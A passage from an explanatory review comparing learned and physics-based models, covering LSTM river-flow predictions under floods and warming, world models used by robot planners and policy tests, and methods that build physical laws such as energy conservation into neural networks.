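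A random split can also leave a gauge in the training data just upstream of a withheld one. The developers therefore ran further tests that withheld whole river systems, climate zones or continents. Predicting flow in an entirely withheld region is harder, and LSTMs aren't always the most accurate models there. *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions* (Bohl, Wood and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which hybrids of an LSTM and HBV predicted flow in withheld regions more accurately than an LSTM alone.

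### Floods larger than those in the training years

In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) trained an LSTM and calibrated SAC-SMA using only years in which a catchment's highest flow was no larger than a 5-year flood. They then tested both models on years with larger floods. They originally reported that SAC-SMA's errors grew faster than the LSTM's as floods became more extreme.

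The code for that comparison mistakenly started each hydrological year on 10 January instead of 1 October, so it split the training and test data incorrectly. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023) published a corrigendum in which the accuracy of both models declined at a similar rate. The LSTM was still more accurate than SAC-SMA for every size of flood, so the corrected result supports the claim that it predicts unseen floods better, but not the claim that its accuracy declines less.

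The National Water Model did best on floods above the 25-year level. However, its developers calibrated it on data from 2009 to 2013, which overlaps the test period, without excluding large floods, so the comparison is unfair to the LSTM. The sample was also small, with 360 annual peaks above that level, compared with 1,260 between the 5-year and 25-year levels.

Frame and colleagues also tested an LSTM that had to conserve water. An ordinary LSTM can drop rain from its memory without accounting for it. In the conserving version, every millimetre has to stay in a memory cell, leave as river flow or pass through a cell that accounts for losses such as evaporation. The researchers expected this to help when rainfall exceeded anything in training, but it made predictions of large floods worse. In the ordinary tests, which the mistake didn't affect, the conserving version was also slightly less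 accurate on most measures.

Their explanation is that a constraint can only remove functions the network could otherwise have learned, so it helps only if it steers training towards a better one. The conserving LSTM still beat SAC-SMA, which also conserves water. This suggests that SAC-SMA's main weakness was its formulas for how water moves between stores.

### A ceiling on the predicted flow

An LSTM can be unable to predict floods as large as those it was trained on. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) trained five LSTMs on data from 196 Swiss catchments. The largest flow in the training data was 183 millimetres in a day, but the highest flow the networks could predict, whatever the weather, averaged 73 millimetres in a day.

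The limit comes from the way an LSTM calculates its output:

flow = b + Σ wₖ oₖ tanh(cₖ).

Here cₖ is the content of memory cell k, oₖ is an output gate between 0 and 1, and b and the weights wₖ are fixed after training. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, each cell can add at most the absolute value of its weight, and the predicted flow can't exceed b + Σ|wₖ|. An LSTM's predictions therefore level off beyond its training data instead of continuing in a roughly straight line, as a ReLU network's do. This limit is stricter than the soft cap that Zhang and colleagues proposed for weather models, because it follows directly from the equations.

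In practice the limit was even lower. Baste and colleagues replaced the rainfall on days of heavy rain in 25 catchments with the amounts expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years. The LSTMs predicted a maximum flow of 60 millimetres, for a day with 304 millimetres of rain. Raising the rain to 1,000 millimetres a day for several days didn't increase that maximum.

The way the cells are updated explains part of this gap:

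cₖ today = fₖ × cₖ yesterday + iₖ × gₖ.

The forget gate fₖ and the input gate iₖ lie between 0 and 1, and the new information gₖ lies between −1 and 1, so one day of rain, however heavy, can add less than 1 to a cell. A cell that starts the day at zero can reach a tanh value of at most 0.76. In many of the one-day tests, cells gained even less because the input gate blocked the new rain or the forget gate discarded what the cell already held. Three days of heavy rain pushed more cells close to their limits. In one catchment, the highest number of nearly saturated cells in any network rose from 32 to 51 out of 64.

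In the three catchments where the effect was clearest, rainfall increased by 39 per cent between the 50-year and 300-year events, but the LSTMs' predicted peak flow increased by only 6 per cent. The peak predicted by a hybrid, in which an LSTM sets the constants of 16 copies of HBV, increased by 51 per cent. Hydrologists normally expect the share of rain that reaches the river to stay the same or grow, because saturated ground can't absorb more. The hybrid's nearly proportional response is therefore more plausible than the LSTMs', but nobody knows whether it is accurate, because these extreme events have no measured outcome. The artificial rain also no longer matched the other weather inputs, and the hybrid's highest prediction, 144 millimetres, was also below the largest flood in training.

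The training data included 66 days with flows above 73 millimetres, so the ceiling isn't simply a failure to extrapolate. Those days made up about 0.01 per cent of the data, so the networks could get them wrong and still fit nearly everything else well. Enlarging the network from 64 to 256 cells and adding 531 US catchments raised the practical limit to 110 millimetres, still far below the largest flow in the combined training data, which was 299 millimetres. Giving the largest errors extra weight in training barely changed the predictions for the most extreme rain.

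On the real heavy-rain days in the test period, the LSTMs had smaller errors than the hybrid (1.08 millimetres compared with 1.22). The LSTM is a reasonable choice for forecasting ordinary floods, but not for designing a dam for a 300-year flood.

### Rivers in a warmer climate

Warmer air evaporates more water, so rivers should usually carry less if rainfall stays the same. The exception is where melting glaciers add to the flow. Wi and Steinschneider used this expectation to check learned and physical models, first in California and then around the Great Lakes.

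In 15 Californian catchments, an LSTM neural network predicted historical flow better than three physical models. When temperatures were raised by 1 to 4 degrees with rainfall unchanged, all three physical models predicted less flow in every catchment, but the LSTM predicted more in six of them. A network trained on 531 US catchments made this apparent mistake in only 27, and 17 of those had at least some permanent snow or ice, so an increase could have been correct in some cases. Training on warmer places therefore seems to help a network predict how warming affects cooler ones.

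In the Great Lakes experiment, the national network made the opposite error. It predicted that warming would cut the flow by 25 per cent, a drop that Wi and Steinschneider considered unrealistically large. Historical temperatures vary with the seasons, sunlight and snow cover, so a network may have difficulty separating the effect of temperature from the effects of the others. Training on more catchments adds more combinations of these conditions, but none in which only the temperature has changed.

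Bohl and colleagues used past warming to test models under changed conditions. They trained the models on data from 1960 to 1990 in 918 Central European catchments and tested them on data from 2000 to 2023. They scored the models by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average flow. The ranges in the table cover their different comparisons.

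| Model | Median efficiency | Change in the warmer period |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.74 to 0.79 | −0.05 to −0.04 |
| Hybrid | 0.68 to 0.71 | −0.03 to 0 |
| HBV | 0.53 to 0.56 | −0.03 to −0.02 |

Bohl and colleagues define generalisation as a small loss of accuracy, and the hybrid lost the least. But the LSTM was still the most accurate model after the warming. With the throwing robot, too, the most accurate model was not the one that lost the least accuracy.

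The LSTM also exaggerated the fall in average flow, simulating a drop of 8.5 to 12.6 per cent when the observed drop was 4.6 to 9.4 per cent. The hybrid and HBV agreed well with the observations. Such an error may barely affect daily accuracy over a few decades, but it matters more in projections of much greater warming. In catchments dominated by snow, all three models lost more accuracy, and by similar amounts, so built-in snow formulas did not guarantee good generalisation.

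### What happens when the equations improve

A physical baseline can predict worse than a learned model because its equations have the wrong form. As with the drag on the ball, calibrating a formula at low values can't correct its errors at high ones. If a store releases a tenth of its water a day when it holds 50 millimetres but three tenths when it holds 150, a model that assumes a fixed fraction and is calibrated on the drier days will predict only a third of the true flow on the wetter ones.

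Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, tested how well a model with better equations could perform. Xia began with a conceptual model that had 11 constants per catchment, looked for systematic errors and added processes that hydrologists had already described, such as water collecting in hollows and plants drawing on groundwater. AI coding agents helped build and test the additions. The resulting model, CaRT⁺, has 35 constants per catchment, which a neural network sets from the catchment's attributes. The model is therefore partly learned, but written equations calculate the daily flow. Xia fitted HBV's constants in the same way. The table gives the median efficiency for 2011 to 2019.

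| Catchments | HBV | CaRT⁺ | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training, Britain | 0.825 | 0.863 | 0.869 |
| In training, US | 0.690 | 0.765 | 0.751 |
| In training, Australia | 0.707 | 0.778 | 0.762 |
| Withheld, Britain | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.723 |
| Withheld, US | 0.632 | 0.674 | 0.719 |
| Withheld, Australia | 0.609 | 0.614 | 0.692 |

For catchments in the training data, the better equations removed most of the LSTM's lead over HBV in Britain and all of it in the US and Australia. The Australian result is the most convincing, because Xia added those catchments only after finalising the equations. An average of three LSTMs still beat an average of three versions of CaRT⁺ in all three regions, by about 0.01 in a typical catchment.

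Models with weak equations can extrapolate very badly. In Australia's driest test years, HBV predicted about two and a half times the observed flow in the median catchment, while CaRT⁺ predicted 17 per cent too much and the LSTM 7 per cent too much. HBV made this error even though it conserves water, and the LSTM came closest with no physical law built in.

Better equations helped less in withheld catchments. In Britain, a catchment-by-catchment comparison found no clear difference between CaRT⁺ and the LSTM, despite the gap in the medians. In Australia, CaRT⁺ was clearly worse, and in the US it did poorly in dry catchments. Xia traces some of the failures to rain that never reaches the gauge, for example because it drains into an aquifer. If this loss can't be inferred from the catchment attributes, a model that conserves water includes the lost water in its predicted river flow. At Castle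 Creek in South Dakota, CaRT⁺ predicted 2.7 times the observed volume, compared with 1.5 times for the LSTM.

Another part of the LSTM's advantage comes from averaging. When several kinds of catchment share the same attributes, an LSTM can predict the average of their flows, which limits its squared error. CaRT⁺ uses only one set of constants, so Xia varied the attributes slightly, ran the model 32 times and averaged the flows. With the larger variations, its score in withheld Australian catchments rose from 0.614 to 0.708 and no longer differed clearly from the LSTM's. Xia compared several amounts of variation on the test data, so the gain may be somewhat optimistic. Even so, it suggests that part of the LSTM's success in new places comes from averaging across familiar kinds of catchment, which it can do without having learned a law that holds everywhere.

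Hedging helps in an unmeasured catchment because other catchments show the range of likely behaviour. It helps much less with a flood beyond the network's output limit, or with warming that no training catchment has experienced. A physical model can calculate both cases without examples, but its accuracy depends on its formulas for runoff, evaporation and snow. The early comparisons overstated the advantage of learning in measured catchments because they tested LSTMs against formulas that Xia has since shown can be improved. In unmeasured catchments, the harder problem is choosing the physical models' constants, and the learned models' lead has lasted better, especially in dry regions.

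## Testing models that robots plan with

A robot that plans chooses its actions by comparing their predicted outcomes. Its model therefore has to be accurate for the actions the planner picks, which may be quite unlike those in its training data. A model can do well on held-out recordings and still be inaccurate for these actions, because the recordings show only what earlier operators or controllers chose to do.

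### How planners find a model's errors

*Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) uses a common type of planner. It generates many action sequences, predicts the outcome of each with a learned model, and scores the outcomes. It then combines the sequences into a plan, giving the most weight to those with high scores. The robot acts, observes the result and plans again. Levy and colleagues warn that such a planner will exploit the model's errors wherever the training data are sparse.

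Suppose a planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted score from 1,000 candidates. Of these, 990 resemble the training data. Each would really earn 5 points, and the model's predictions for them are typically off by 0.1. The other ten are unusual. Each would really earn 3 points, but the predictions are typically off by 2, as often too high as too low. The highest predicted score among the familiar plans is about 5.3. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, at least one unusual plan will beat that score about 73 per cent of the time, and the planner will choose a plan that is really 2 points worse than any of the 990 familiar ones.

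Across all 1,000 plans, the model's typical error is only 0.22 points, so it would look reliable in a test of average accuracy. But a plan can score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it. Choosing the highest score therefore favours overrated plans as well as good ones, so the planner can find the model's weak points without any information about where they are.

Training a policy inside a model carries the same risk. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries many actions, and training makes those that earn a reward more likely. If the model wrongly predicts that an object sticks to the gripper, training can favour a movement that works only because of this mistake. Physical simulators have the same problem, because training can exploit errors from a wrong friction coefficient as well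 as errors from a neural network.

One remedy is to train the model on bad actions as well as good ones. Levy and colleagues compared two training sets of equal size for a simulated robot arm. One contained only the movements of an expert policy, while the other also included weaker policies and random disturbances, which produced mistakes and recoveries. With the mixed data, the robot inserted a peg in 90 per cent of attempts and screwed in a table leg in 85 per cent. With only expert data, the rates were 10 and 5 per cent. The robot also learned to estimate how promising each situation was from the same data, so worse predictions of motion may not explain the whole drop.

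Users of physical simulators often vary the constants instead. *Combining Physical Simulators and Object-Based Networks for Control* (2019) describes changing values that are hard to estimate, such as friction, to produce an ensemble of predictions. A plan that works only at one value of friction then fails in most of the ensemble. As with climate projections, varying the constants doesn't protect against a wrong formula. Planners can also penalise plans whose predictions are uncertain, if the model can estimate that uncertainty.

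### How errors grow over a plan

Two assumptions are enough to bound how far a rollout can drift from reality. First, the model's one-step prediction is off by at most e at every state the robot would really pass through. Second, the model's predictions from any two states differ by at most L times the distance between those states, so L measures the model's sensitivity to its starting state.

After one step, the error is at most e. The model makes its second prediction from a state that is already off by up to e, which contributes an error of at most Le, and the prediction itself adds up to e more. Continuing in this way gives, after H steps,

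error ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1).

When L is 1, the sum is He. The table gives the bound in metres for a one-step error of 0.01 metres, or 1 centimetre.

| Sensitivity, L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 |

If the sensitivity is below 1, the system dampens differences, as friction does for a marble settling in a dip, and the error can never exceed e/(1 − L), which is 10 centimetres in the table. With a sensitivity of 1.1, making each step twice as accurate only halves the bound, while shortening the plan from 50 steps to 10 cuts it by a factor of about 70.

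The bound is a worst case, and real errors may partly cancel. It applies equally to learned and physical models because it depends only on the size of the errors and the sensitivity. But e must cover the states and actions in the plan. If someone measures an error of 1 centimetre on recorded actions and the planner then chooses different ones, the true value of e may be much larger.

Frequent replanning limits the damage from prediction errors, because each new rollout starts from a fresh observation. Levy and colleagues predicted five steps (one second) ahead for a robot arm and 25 steps (half a second) ahead for a four-legged robot. A separate network estimated how promising the predicted end state was. This allows the motion predictions to be short, but the robot depends on that network to give a low score to, for example, a badly held peg that will cause trouble later.

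### Friction and impact

The bound is of little use when objects collide, because tiny differences can have large effects. A cube that lands almost balanced on an edge may fall either way, so two nearly identical starting states can end with different faces up, and L would have to be very large to allow for that.

Impacts are difficult to calculate even when the engineer knows the physical laws. Hard objects barely deform, so the force between them rises from zero to a large value within a tiny distance. A physics engine (a general-purpose program for simulating moving objects) can treat the objects as perfectly rigid, but must then solve a set of contact equations that takes a lot of computation. It can instead treat them as slightly springy, but then needs very short time steps to be accurate. Popular engines therefore compromise. Drake uses stiff springs with damping, MuJoCo softens contacts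 to speed up the calculation, and Bullet may stop before it reaches an exact solution.

*Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) tested these three engines on 550 real tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. The recordings came from *ContactNets* (Pfrommer, Halm and Posa, 2020), which used three cameras to track the cube 148 times a second. Acosta and colleagues tuned each engine's friction, stiffness and damping to fit the tosses, then measured how closely the simulated cube followed the real one.

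| Engine | Position error (% of cube width) | Rotation error (degrees) | Best-fitting friction coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5 | 16.5 | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 14.9 | 16.5 | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1 | 21.7 | 0.22 |

On average, the simulated cube was 1.4 to 2.5 centimetres out of place, which may be accurate enough for some tasks but not others. The rotation errors varied widely between tosses. In some of the worst cases, the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced, and the two came to rest on different faces. Acosta and colleagues found no property that clearly separated the difficult tosses from the rest, but in many of the difficult ones, an edge or corner struck the table while sliding.

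None of the best-fitting friction coefficients was very close to 0.18, the value the researchers measured by tilting the surface. The tuned constants were probably compensating for other flaws in the contact formulas. An engine tuned on tosses might therefore predict badly what happens when a robot does something else with the cube, such as pushing it gently. If the coefficients mean the same thing in every engine, which they may not, a steady sideways push would start to move the 0.37-kilogram cube at about 0.4 newtons in Drake and 1.3 in Bullet, compared with about 0.65 using the measured coefficient.

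The engines did fairly well on a more complicated system, a two-legged robot called Cassie. Acosta and colleagues also simulated it landing from 22 jumps. Drake and MuJoCo both reproduced how quickly its body slowed down, although the researchers compared only 50 milliseconds around each impact. When Cassie landed on the backs of its feet, it twisted too far in both simulations, perhaps because the engines represent each contact as a point, which can't resist twisting as a real patch of rubber does.

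Learned models have a different difficulty with impacts. A neural network's output usually changes smoothly with its input, whereas a cube's velocity changes almost instantly when it hits the table. *Graph network simulators can learn discontinuous, rigid contact dynamics* (Allen, Guevara and colleagues, 2023) showed that general-purpose graph networks could learn these jumps without the special contact components that many researchers had thought necessary. The networks predicted real cube tosses more accurately than highly engineered robotics simulators did, even when trained on only 8 to 16 tosses.

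This is one of the clearest wins for learned models, because the predictions were tested against real motion and the training sets were tiny. A flexible network can fit effects that an engine's contact formula leaves out, which tuning a few constants can't do. But new tosses of the same cube are only a mild test of generalisation. A user can enter a new object's mass and shape into an engine, whereas a network can't learn how motion depends on either from recordings of a single cube. The engine may therefore do better when the robot picks up a different object.

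Friction also depends on properties that are hard to observe, such as dust, wear and how tightly the fingers grip. A secure grasp and one about to slip may look the same on camera. *WorldArena 2.0*, a benchmark for robot world models, includes touch sensing because images alone don't reliably reveal contact, force or slip. Without this information, both networks and physics engines rely on guesses.

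### Replaying a robot's actions in a video model

Many learned models for robots generate video. Physics benchmarks for ordinary video generators test whether a scene develops plausibly by itself, but planning requires predictions of how the outcome depends on the robot's actions. If the gripper closes two centimetres to the left of an apple, the video should show the apple staying where it is. A video of a successful grasp might look just as realistic, but it would lead the planner to rate a bad action as a good one.

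In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave video models the first frame of a real recording and the exact commands the robot received, then compared the rest of the video, as the models generated it, with what really happened. The tasks were picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Episodes lasted about two minutes and contained several attempts, of which about 40 per cent failed. In one case, the real gripper missed a piece of fruit, but the generated video showed it picking the fruit up.

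The table shows results for human-operated episodes on the AgiBot G2, a two-armed robot. The outcome score uses a model that interprets images to measure whether each attempt ended in the right state, such as with a drawer open. The alignment score measures whether the arms and objects were in the right places throughout. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Outcome, first 30 seconds | Outcome, full episode | Alignment, first 30 seconds | Alignment, full episode |
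|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |

About 60 per cent of the attempts succeeded, so a model that showed every attempt succeeding would get roughly 60 per cent of the outcomes right. Only GE-Sim 2.0 did clearly better than this baseline in the first 30 seconds, and over full episodes it did about as well as the baseline. The comparison is rough because an outcome can involve several conditions and a model can also lose points for distorted images.

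Every model in the benchmark had higher alignment scores for the robot's arms than for the objects they handled. In the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 Nano, a version of Nvidia's Cosmos 3, scored 89.4 for the position of the arms and 45.4 for the objects, while IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. The commands largely determine where an arm goes, but an object's motion also depends on contact, so a model can follow the commands closely and still be wrong about their effects. In one test, a generated arm moved almost correctly but left open a drawer that the real robot had closed.

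Training data may explain some of the imagined successes. Robot recordings often consist of demonstrations in which nearly every grasp works, and a model can fit them by learning that an object rises after the gripper closes. Duan and colleagues therefore included failed or clumsy attempts in about a fifth of each AgiBot training episode. The models still made many mistakes on the test episodes, where failures were about twice as common.

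GE-Sim 2.0 may have done best because it receives maps that mark the gripper's position and orientation in the image. It had also trained on data from an earlier AgiBot robot that resembles the G2. On YAM, a robot with a different shape, its lead over the next-best model in the combined score fell from 19.9 points to 6.8. The training data for YAM also came from different scenes and tasks, so the drop isn't due to the robot's shape alone.

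The researchers also recorded 60 episodes in which a learned policy controlled the AgiBot, hesitating, jittering and correcting its movements more than a human operator does. IRASim had the highest outcome score on these, at 62.2 compared with 57.0 for GE-Sim 2.0, but each score has an uncertainty of about 7 points, so the order could be due to chance. GE-Sim 2.0 scored much higher on alignment, at 78.7 compared with 51.6. A model that draws the arm accurately may still predict wrongly whether a grasp will hold, which a planner may need to know.

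Duan and colleagues didn't include a physics engine, so their results show that video models respond imperfectly to actions, but not that physical models respond better. To simulate the same episodes, an engineer would have to measure or estimate the shape, weight and friction of every object. That would be hard for wet cups and crumpled towels, and the engine might also make serious errors.

### Predicting how and when a policy fails

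Engineers also use world models to test policies before trying them on a robot. The policy chooses an action, the model generates the next image, and the policy uses that image to choose its next action. This is more demanding than replaying recorded actions, because a wrong image can change all the policy's later actions.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether policies fail in the same way inside a learned model as in a reference environment. The reference for the main results was RoboTwin, a physics simulator of a two-armed robot, so these results measure agreement with another model, not with reality. The benchmark also includes two tasks on a real humanoid robot.

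The researchers ran five policies on the same 20 tasks in RoboTwin and in seven learned models. For each task, they calculated the correlation between the policies' success rates in the learned model and in RoboTwin. The best model, DW05, averaged 0.60, and the others ranged from −0.31 to 0.26. When the RoboTwin runs were repeated, their success rates correlated with the original ones at 0.94, so random variation explains little of the disagreement. Most of these models would be almost no help in choosing a policy.

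Even DW05 had an average correlation of only 0.05 for the stages at which policies failed. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the smallest block in 66 per cent of its RoboTwin runs and failed while placing a block in 16 per cent. In DreamDojo, the figures were 6 and 46 per cent. An engineer who relied on DreamDojo would try to improve how the policy places blocks, when its main problem was grasping the smallest one.

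Zhang and colleagues then looked for small changes in an object's position, orientation or size that altered a policy's success rate by at least 30 percentage points. They found 60 such changes in RoboTwin and checked them with new runs. Across the seven learned models, 95 per cent of the predicted changes in success rate were too small. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced the success rate from 100 per cent to zero. Two models predicted a drop of 20 points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement.

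A robot tested only in such a model would seem more robust than it is. However, the 60 pairs include only cases in which the real success rate changed, so they don't show how often a model predicts a sudden failure that never happens. Each estimate from a learned model also came from just ten runs per condition. That makes individual figures imprecise, but chance can't easily explain why so many of the errors are in the same direction.

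### From simulated practice to real robots

The most direct test is to train a policy inside a model and then run it on a real robot. This measures what engineers care about, even if the model's predictions are far from perfect. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared a policy trained in a learned video model with one trained in SIMPLER, a physics-based simulator built to imitate the same robot and tasks. Both started from a policy trained on human demonstrations. Training in the learned model used attempts of up to 40 steps, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, judged whether the generated video showed success.

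The researchers then tested the policies on a real robot arm, with 50 attempts at each task. The table gives the percentage that succeeded.

| Task | Demonstrations only | Further training in SIMPLER | Further training in the video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 40 | 34 | 58 |
| Close a drawer | 62 | 74 | 62 |
| Put an aubergine in a sink | 4 | 32 | 72 |
| Put an aubergine in a basket | 8 | 40 | 78 |

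Training in the learned model gave better results on three of the four tasks, even though only the SIMPLER policy had practised in digital copies of the four test scenes. This is strong evidence that an imperfect video model can be more useful than a hand-built simulator for teaching a robot.

This result is weaker evidence that the video model predicts motion more accurately. Simulated images can look different from a real camera's, which may make a policy perform worse even if the simulated motion is correct. In SIMPLER, the starting policy also completed most tasks so rarely that the researchers had to reward partial progress, whereas the video model's policy was rewarded only for finishing. A fairer test of the predictions would use the same images, rewards and practice tasks for both policies.

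Sharma and colleagues could also train a policy for a new scene from a single photograph. After practising in videos generated from a photograph of the test drawer, the policy closed the real drawer every time, up from 62 per cent, but it generally became worse at the other tasks. They acknowledge the method doesn't work when the starting image is too different from the video model's training data, and warn that policies may exploit unrealistic physics in the generated videos.

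Some of the other results come from testing policies inside the same video model they were trained in. For example, practising with more varied instructions raised the success rate in that model from 74 to 81 per cent. Such a test can't show whether a policy has learned to exploit the model's errors, because training and testing share the same errors. The trials on the real robot are much better evidence.

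Learned models may be most attractive for materials that are hard to simulate. In *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, Wang, Chou and colleagues show videos of real robots folding cloth, inserting a plug and pushing a block with policies trained only on data from a learned model. The videos show that such policies can transfer to real robots, but not how often they do. Users can move the simulated arms in an online demonstration, and Wang and colleagues warn that the cloth will look strange if the arms move to positions that are not in the training data.

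Physical simulators also have a strong record, especially for walking robots, which often learn in simulation with varied friction and other constants before they walk on real ground. Newer systems combine learned and physical models. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes reconstructing a real task in simulation, using generated scenes and whatever physical modelling the task needs, and then varying the objects, lighting and physics. The company reports that policies trained entirely in these simulations transfer to several kinds of robot, and that tests in simulation predict which policies will do better on hardware.

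Levy and colleagues trained a learned model in a physical simulator, then corrected it with real data. The simulator provided many examples of mistakes that would be slow and expensive to collect on a robot. On hardware, they updated only the part of the model that predicts motion and left unchanged the parts that process observations and estimate progress. They reasoned that a peg close to its hole indicates progress in both simulation and reality, even if the same command moves the peg slightly differently in each.

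The learned model at first reproduced the simulator's errors. When the four-legged robot walked up a Teflon-covered slope, the model predicted that a front foot would grip, but it slipped. After training on data from the real robot, the model correctly predicted the slip, and its average error on a run held out of training fell from 0.076 to 0.019 in its internal units. The planner then chose different movements. Across two assembly tasks and two walking tasks, 15 to 30 minutes of real data clearly improved performance, and the robots typically scored about twice as high as with the best competing method.

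This shows that a learned model can adapt quickly to a surface its original training didn't prepare it for, if the robot can collect some data there. The competing methods adjusted policies directly or imitated demonstrations. None planned with a physics engine whose friction had been retuned on the same real data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the learned model adapted better than a physical model could have.

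## Building known physics into a learned model

Levy and colleagues combined the two kinds of model by training a network in a simulator and then correcting it with real data. Designers can also build known physics into the learned model. The options range from a mild penalty during training for violating the physics to replacing the network with an equation. The more physics a method imposes, the less is left for the data to determine, which helps if the physics is right and does harm if it is wrong.

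### A physics term in the training loss

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which normally measures how far predictions are from recorded outcomes. A physics-informed loss adds a penalty for breaking a known law:

loss = prediction error + w × violation of the law.

For a ball in flight without air resistance, the violation could be the squared change in its total energy over one predicted step. The designer can calculate this without a recorded outcome, so the penalty can also be applied to invented throws at speeds missing from the data. The weight w determines how much the law counts relative to the data.

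The penalty acts only during training, and only at the states where the designer calculates it. After training, nothing prevents the network's predictions from violating the law. If the network adds 0.1 per cent to the energy at each step, a single-step test may miss the error, but after 5,000 steps the energy will be about 150 times too large.

A penalty based on the wrong law pulls a network's predictions away from correct data. Suppose friction removes 1 per cent of a system's energy at each step, and the designer penalises any predicted change in energy as heavily as an error in predicting that change. The network then does best by predicting a loss of 0.5 per cent per step.

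*Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* includes a small test of a related loss. It adds a term to an ordinary network's loss that compares the energy of the network's predictions with the energy in the data over 50 steps. The network's rollouts still failed completely, while a network with physics built into its architecture succeeded with the same term. This is weak evidence about physics-informed losses in general, because the test used one simulated system and the term matched recorded energies instead of enforcing a law.

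### Fixing a law in the architecture

A network's architecture can make some violations of known physics impossible. The simplest case is a symmetry. A throw works the same way ten metres to the left, so a designer can give the network only the distances between objects and not their absolute positions. Its predictions will then be the same in both places, even if all the training data came from one of them. The network can still learn the wrong effect of distance. If the wind is stronger on one side of the field, a network without the ball's absolute position will do no better than predict an average.

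Conservation of energy takes more work. In Hamiltonian mechanics, a system's state consists of positions q and momenta p (mass times velocity), and a function H(q, p) gives its total energy. The slopes of H determine the motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, H is p²/2m + kq²/2. The equations then give dq/dt = p/m, which is the velocity, and dp/dt = −kq, which is the force of the spring. A Hamiltonian neural network learns H, and the program calculates the motion from its slopes. Whatever function the network has learned,

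dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt) = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0.

H, the network's estimate of the energy, therefore stays constant in both familiar and unfamiliar states, but the estimate may be wrong. The derivation also assumes continuous time, so a simulation that moves in steps needs an integration rule that keeps errors in the energy from building up.

Forcing a model to conserve energy makes its predictions worse when the system has friction. Suppose a mass on a spring starts 1 metre from its resting point, and friction drains its energy at a rate of 10 per cent per second. After 30 seconds it has 5 per cent of its energy left and swings only 22 centimetres each way. A Hamiltonian network that reproduced the first swing would still predict swings of nearly 1 metre.

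More data can't solve this problem. With friction, every path ends at the resting point. H is constant along each path, so it must have the same value everywhere as at the resting point. Its slopes are then all zero, and the model predicts no motion. Designers can add a friction term and fit its strength to the data. Even building in a correct law may not help. Requiring a river model to conserve water made its predictions of large floods worse.

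### Correcting a physical simulator

A residual model adds a learned correction to the output of a physical simulator, so the network has to learn only the simulator's errors. For example, TossingBot's hybrid controller learns a correction to the release speed given by a ballistic formula.

Without air resistance, a ball thrown at v metres per second and 45 degrees over level ground travels v²/9.8 metres. Suppose air resistance makes a heavy ball thrown at 10 metres per second land 0.1 metres short. As long as the shortfall is small, it grows roughly with the fourth power of the speed, so at 20 metres per second it is about 1.6 metres and the ball lands at 39.2. Now suppose the recorded throws stop at 10 metres per second, and a network extends the trend at that speed in a straight line. A network that learned the whole distance would predict 30.1 metres. A network that learned only the shortfall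 would predict 0.5 metres, and subtracting this from the formula's 40.8 gives 40.3. This hybrid is off by 1.1 metres instead of 9.1 because the formula accounts for most of the change in distance between the two speeds.

The advantage shrinks as the simulator's errors grow, because the learned correction is no more reliable outside the training data than any other network's output. The correction can also violate the physical laws written into the simulator.

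Several recent ocean models use this approach. According to *New Wine in an Old Bottle* (2026), purely learned ocean forecasts drift and lose their small-scale eddies over several weeks, and they have no built-in conservation of volume, heat or salt. *NeuralOGCM* (2025) presents a hybrid that learns the constants in its physical equations together with a neural correction. Learning both at once can improve the fit, but a wrong constant may go unnoticed if the correction compensates for it in the training data.

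In tests of another hybrid, *HybridOM* (2026), the neural part mattered most for short-term accuracy. When the researchers removed the physical equations, forecasts drifted by day 50, especially for currents. With the equations in place, cutting one part of the network from eight layers to two made forecasts only slightly worse. This is evidence that physics stabilises long forecasts, but not that the hybrid would work in a much warmer ocean.

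### Learning the missing processes inside a solver

A network can replace only a simulator's parameterisations instead of correcting the whole simulator. The best-known example is NeuralGCM (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2024, *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*), which combines a physical solver with a neural network. The solver, called the dynamical core, calculates how large-scale air movements change the wind, temperature, pressure and water content. The network estimates the effects of everything else, including clouds, radiation, rainfall and air movements too small for the grid.

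The network works on one vertical column of air at a time. It receives the conditions in that column and how they vary horizontally, along with sunlight, sea surface temperature and sea ice. It outputs how fast the unresolved processes are changing each variable. NeuralGCM adds these rates to those from the dynamical core and steps the atmosphere forward. To save computation, it typically keeps the network's rates fixed for 30 simulated minutes while the solver takes several shorter steps.

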